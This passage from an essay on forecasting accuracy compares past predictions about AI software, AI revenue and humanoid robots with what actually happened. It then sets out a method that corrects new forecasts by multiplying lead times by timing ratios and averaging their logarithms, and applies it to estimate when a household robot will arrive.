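| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

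Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. The researchers had expected a wait of about 29 years, so the timing ratio is about 0.06. Opinion had already moved by 2025, when the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. Todd had thought it only 7% likely by the end of 2027.

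He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how test scores grow. Progress was following a curve on which going from 2% to 4% was as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects scores to rise by the same number of points each year will fall further behind over time.

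Todd's conclusion about company leaders depends on how we measure lateness. He says that what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. The error is small in months, but the timing ratio is between 1 and 3, and a ratio of 3 is as bad as that of Elon Musk's 2013 forecast about automated driving.

The review also covers a short and unusual period. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak signs of the opposite bias, with forecasters expecting progress too soon. People could overestimate AI software again if progress slows.

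### People who still expected too much

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger that tracks the "loudest" public predictions, had settled five of them by September 2026. Only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four misses were predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that, by the end of 2025, AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and choosing the loudest ones favors bold claims. But three of the four misses are at least partly about AI replacing people at work, which is much harder to achieve than a high test score.

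The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes AI automating its own research and becoming superhuman during 2027, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to roughly 75%, which means a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. They were grading their own scenario, but Todd's range of 70 to 90% is similar. This is a small error for a scenario that many readers would have considered extreme.

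Sceptics made mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that by October 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver had said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. Cowen was far closer, since in July 2026 the Institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters on the Institute's own test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the predictions of a well-known critic who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, though Meta's revenue grew by 22% the next year.

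### Did the pattern hold?

In the 2000s record, one of 13 forecasts about robots and cars came true on time, compared with five of ten about software. The gap between the two groups is wider among forecasts made since 2015.

| Subject | Forecasts from the 2000s | Forecasts since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Nearly all too early | Still too early, except for cautious ones such as Brooks's |
| What software can do | Mixed | Roughly right in the 2016 survey, mostly too late since 2022 |
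| Use of new technology | Nearly all too early | Too late on AI revenue, too early on AI replacing workers |

The last row shows the real change. Forecasts of adoption in the 2000s were almost always too optimistic, partly because many predicted that households would buy a new machine. A chatbot runs on the phone or computer that people already have, so a company can reach millions of customers soon after the program works. Replacing an employee still takes much longer, because the program has to do the whole job reliably and the employer has to reorganise the work around it. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

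Driverless taxis don't fit fully into either group. Companies developing them have to deal with heavy machinery, regulators and streets, and were late for years. But Waymo tripled its number of cities in 2026, when even Brooks, who follows the company closely, had expected it only to double.

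## How much weight should a current prediction get?

A date that someone gives today is more useful once you have corrected it for the errors people made in similar forecasts. The record suggests this procedure:

1. Restate the prediction so that an observable fact could settle it.
2. Decide whether it is about a capability, a product or adoption.
3. Find the most similar group of old forecasts with known results.
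4. Multiply the lead time by that group's typical timing ratio (the time things actually took, divided by the time forecasters allowed).
5. Combine the result with other forecasts, and put a wide range around it.

The arithmetic is easy. Choosing the group takes judgement, and a bad choice can make a prediction worse.

### What exactly did they predict?

In April 2026 the robot maker 1X announced in *NEO Factory* (2026) that it would start delivering its humanoid, NEO, to customers' homes that year. It also expected to be able to make 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. 1X gave dates only for deliveries and factory output. It wrote that NEO would "eventually" handle household chores, so the announcement is not a prediction that robots will be doing the housework by 2027.

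Tesla's latest date is for deliveries to businesses, not homes. In October 2026 Elon Musk expected to deliver the company's Optimus humanoid to outside customers around the end of 2027. Those customers would be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

Predictions need a separate date for adoption. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reports that companies sold 36,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, including small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. To reach Musk's 100 million, sales would have to roughly quadruple every year through 2031. Brooks points out that technologies such as home electricity and container shipping each took more than 50 years of large-scale deployment to reshape the economy.

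Some forecasts also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The experts' median year was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057, based on their other answers.

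### Choosing a group and its ratio

A forecast's subject and level seem to matter more than the type of forecaster. The best available comparison for a prediction about a household humanoid is therefore the 13 scored forecasts about robots and cars, although they include all three levels.

Seven of those 13 things still hadn't arrived in December 2026, so we know only the minimum ratio for each. If we treat the minimums as final, the median is 1.6, which is too low.

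Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each unfinished case as "still waiting" until its record stops, and then leaves it out. For the 13 forecasts, the share still waiting after a ratio of 1.6 is

12/13 × 9/11 × 6/7 ≈ 65%.

Each fraction is the share of the remaining cases still waiting after the next arrival. The fraction for the arrival at 2.2 is 2/3, and multiplying by it brings the result below half, to 43%. The median is therefore about 2.2, so a robot promised in one year would typically take a little over two.

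### Combining several forecasts

If forecast *i* has lead time *L*ᵢ, timing ratio *r*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, then

combined lead time = exp(Σ *w*ᵢ × ln(*r*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ)), where the weights add up to 1.

This method corrects each lead time, averages the natural logarithms of the corrected times, and then exponentiates that average. The corrected lead times must all start from the same day.

Logarithms suit these errors because delays tend to multiply. If a robot needs 1.5 times as many rounds of testing as planned, and each round takes twice as long, the testing takes three times as long. If one project takes twice as long as predicted and another takes half as long, the ordinary average of the ratios is 1.25, which makes the forecasters look too optimistic even though the two errors are equally large. Averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of 1 because the two errors cancel out.

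Logarithms also stop one distant date from dominating the result. For waits of two and 200 years, the ordinary average is 101 years and the formula gives 20.

People who combine probabilities often do something similar. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds. It combines forecasts of 1% and 50% into about 9%, whereas an ordinary average gives about 25%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which logarithmic pooling worked very well on real data. These results only indirectly support using logarithms on dates.

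A forecast's weight should depend on how unreliable it still is after correction. A company that always takes exactly twice as long as it promises would deserve a lot of weight, because you could double its dates. In theory, if the forecasts' errors are independent, each weight should be proportional to 1 divided by the square of the forecast's typical error in logarithms. If one forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of three and another by a factor of two, the first gets about 28% of the weight and the second about 72%.

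Independent forecasters don't automatically deserve more weight. In late 2025, the combined forecast of 23 people on Metaculus (2024) was that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks by the end of 2030. Bank of America forecast 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If shipments grow at a steady rate between those years, the five-year total would be only about 2.4 million for all purposes, including factories.

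Agreement between forecasters can also be misleading. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), averaging the logarithms of the odds is exactly right when two forecasts rest on the same evidence. If the forecasters had separate evidence, their agreement should make us more confident than either forecast alone would. If ten people agree after watching the same robot videos, their agreement is little reason to narrow the range.

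The formula can't include someone who says "never", so the chance that the thing never arrives needs a separate estimate.

### When will a robot do the housework?

Mantic's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* reproduces a resolution criterion from the betting site Manifold that we can use here. The robot has to do a range of chores, including basic pet care, and follow the household's instructions. It must work at least as well as most people and take no more than about five times as long. The criterion is about what the robot can do, so a robot on wheels might qualify, and a humanoid could take longer to develop.

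The company forecast comes from Brett Adcock, who runs the American humanoid maker Figure. According to OODA Loop, he predicted that in 2026 humanoids would be able to do unsupervised tasks lasting several days in homes they had never been in. The independent forecast comes from Metaculus (2024), where in 2025 the median prediction of 53 people for a "reliable and general household robot" was August 2032. We can measure both from the start of 2026.

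We apply the ratio of 2.2 to Adcock's lead time. We give the Metaculus date a ratio of 1, which leaves it unchanged, because there is no comparable group of scored crowd forecasts about robots. Adcock's forecast gets a quarter of the weight because he is one person with a product to sell and past company forecasts varied widely in accuracy.

| | Adcock (Figure) | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time in years (*L*) | 1 | 6.6 |
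| Timing ratio (*r*) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Corrected lead time (*r* × *L*) | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.79 | 1.89 |
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 1.89 ≈ 1.61, and exp(1.61) is about 5.0 years. The combined forecast is therefore the start of 2031.

We can base the range on the Metaculus forecasters' uncertainty. They gave a 25% chance of a robot by April 2029 and a 75% chance by June 2038. The waits until those dates are about half and twice their median wait. Halving and doubling a wait of five years gives a range from mid-2028 to the start of 2036. Even if this range is right, there is only about a 50% chance that the robot arrives within it.

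The combined date changes a lot with some of the choices:

| Change | Combined date |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Late 2029 |
| Ratio of 3 for Adcock | Mid-2031 |
| Figure's plan for 2028 in place of Adcock's prediction for 2026 | August 2032 |
| Ratio of 2.2 for Metaculus as well | Early 2035 |

The third row uses a roadmap that Adcock gave in Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot*. Figure would put a small number of robots in homes in 2026 to measure how often people have to step in, then run growing trials in 2027 and 2028 that eventually involve thousands of robots. This is much more cautious than predicting unsupervised work in 2026, and is probably a better guide to what Figure expects.

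Other evidence mostly points to a later date. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. The formula can't use this forecast because it gives no arrival date, but his record on robots is very good. A Wall Street analyst quoted in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* expected the technology for a humanoid that does household chores to take about another decade, until around 2035. 24 Канал's *Опрос SoftServe показал, когда роботы станут частью повседневной жизни* (2026) reports that 85% of 61 specialists at the software company SoftServe thought robots would need at least five to ten years to become a normal part of daily life. This forecast is about adoption, so it could be consistent with a working robot in 2031.

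The Metaculus date may also be outdated. Metaculus has a related question on whether a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030, and the forecast rose from about 45% in late 2025 to 74% in mid-2026. But a robot could meet that description and still be bad at housework. The second half of the range, from 2031 to 2036, seems more likely than the first.

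### A case where the correction would have misled you

The same correction would have made forecasts of AI software much worse. One current forecast of this kind is the expert panel's 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The 277 experts answered in August and September 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

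Someone who had learned from robots that things take 2.2 times as long as predicted would have changed the experts' estimate from 15 years to 33, or about 2058. OpenAI published its solution to one of the problems after about one year, so the experts' date was about 14 years too late and the adjusted date about 32 years too late.

The ten scored software forecasts from the 2000s have a median ratio of about 1. Using that group would have left the date at 2040, which was still far too late, but the procedure wouldn't have added to the error.

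A more ordinary forecast has the same problem. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. Applying the robot ratio would move that date to about 2036. METR's figure for May was 3.1 hours. If it then doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's main measure does, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

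### When to drop a correction

It makes sense to drop a correction for past delays when their causes no longer apply. Robots were late partly because of problems with hands, batteries, safety and the cost of machines, none of which affects a program that proves theorems. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) makes the related point that people can copy software but have to build each robot.

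In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one contributor recalls visiting a university with small delivery robots six years earlier and thinking such robots would soon be everywhere. The robot company has grown a lot since then, but the experience taught the contributor to expect anything in the physical world to take longer than people think.

If newer forecasts on the same subject no longer err in the old direction, that is another reason to drop the correction and return the ratio to 1. Even a surprise as large as the one in mathematics shouldn't immediately move the ratio far below 1. The ratio there was 0.06, and applying it to the experts' AGI date of 2050 would give 2027, which is a very confident forecast to base on one surprise.

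A forecaster may also have allowed for delays already, in which case correcting the date again would count them twice. But a later date isn't always more careful. Figure planned to start testing robots in homes in 2025, according to New Atlas' *Figure's humanoid robots will take on your household chores this year* (2025), and its later roadmap gives 2026. Fortune (2024) reported a delay to Optimus more than two years before Musk's latest one. *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk warned of an "agonizingly slow" start to production. He still announced another delay in October. A company's revised dates need the same correction as its original ones unless they have proved more accurate.

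The correction still applies to humanoids, even though AI is improving fast, because all of a robot's hardware and software has to work, and the slowest part to develop determines the date. Musk told investors that Optimus's hands, durability and AI all still needed work, and agreed that the hand was the main problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. The AI also depends partly on hardware, because Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect data, according to Lambert.

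### How far can you trust the old ratios?

The median ratio of 2.2 depends heavily on the Japan Robot Association's forecast for 2010, which has come true only if we use the higher estimate of the market's size. If we use the IFR's figures, the median rises to 3.

The 13 forecasts also come from only ten sources, because three of them, including the Japanese association, made two each. Keeping one forecast from each source gives a median of 2.2 or 3, depending on which of the Japanese association's two forecasts is kept. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the seven unfulfilled forecasts will come true at about the same rate as the others. If several of them never do, the true median could be much higher.

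Most of these 13 predictions were bold, so the ratio is probably too high for ordinary predictions. A supplier's estimate of next year's sales probably needs a much smaller correction than a promise of a robot in every home.

The forecasters have changed too. The largest AI companies now pursue AGI openly, and their staff have far more evidence and far more money at stake than the AGI researchers polled in 2009. Robot companies also have different incentives. Engelberger needed investors for a prototype, while 1X took orders for 10,000 robots in five days and will disappoint thousands of customers if it is late. That could make 1X more careful about its dates, but an early date also helps to attract orders.
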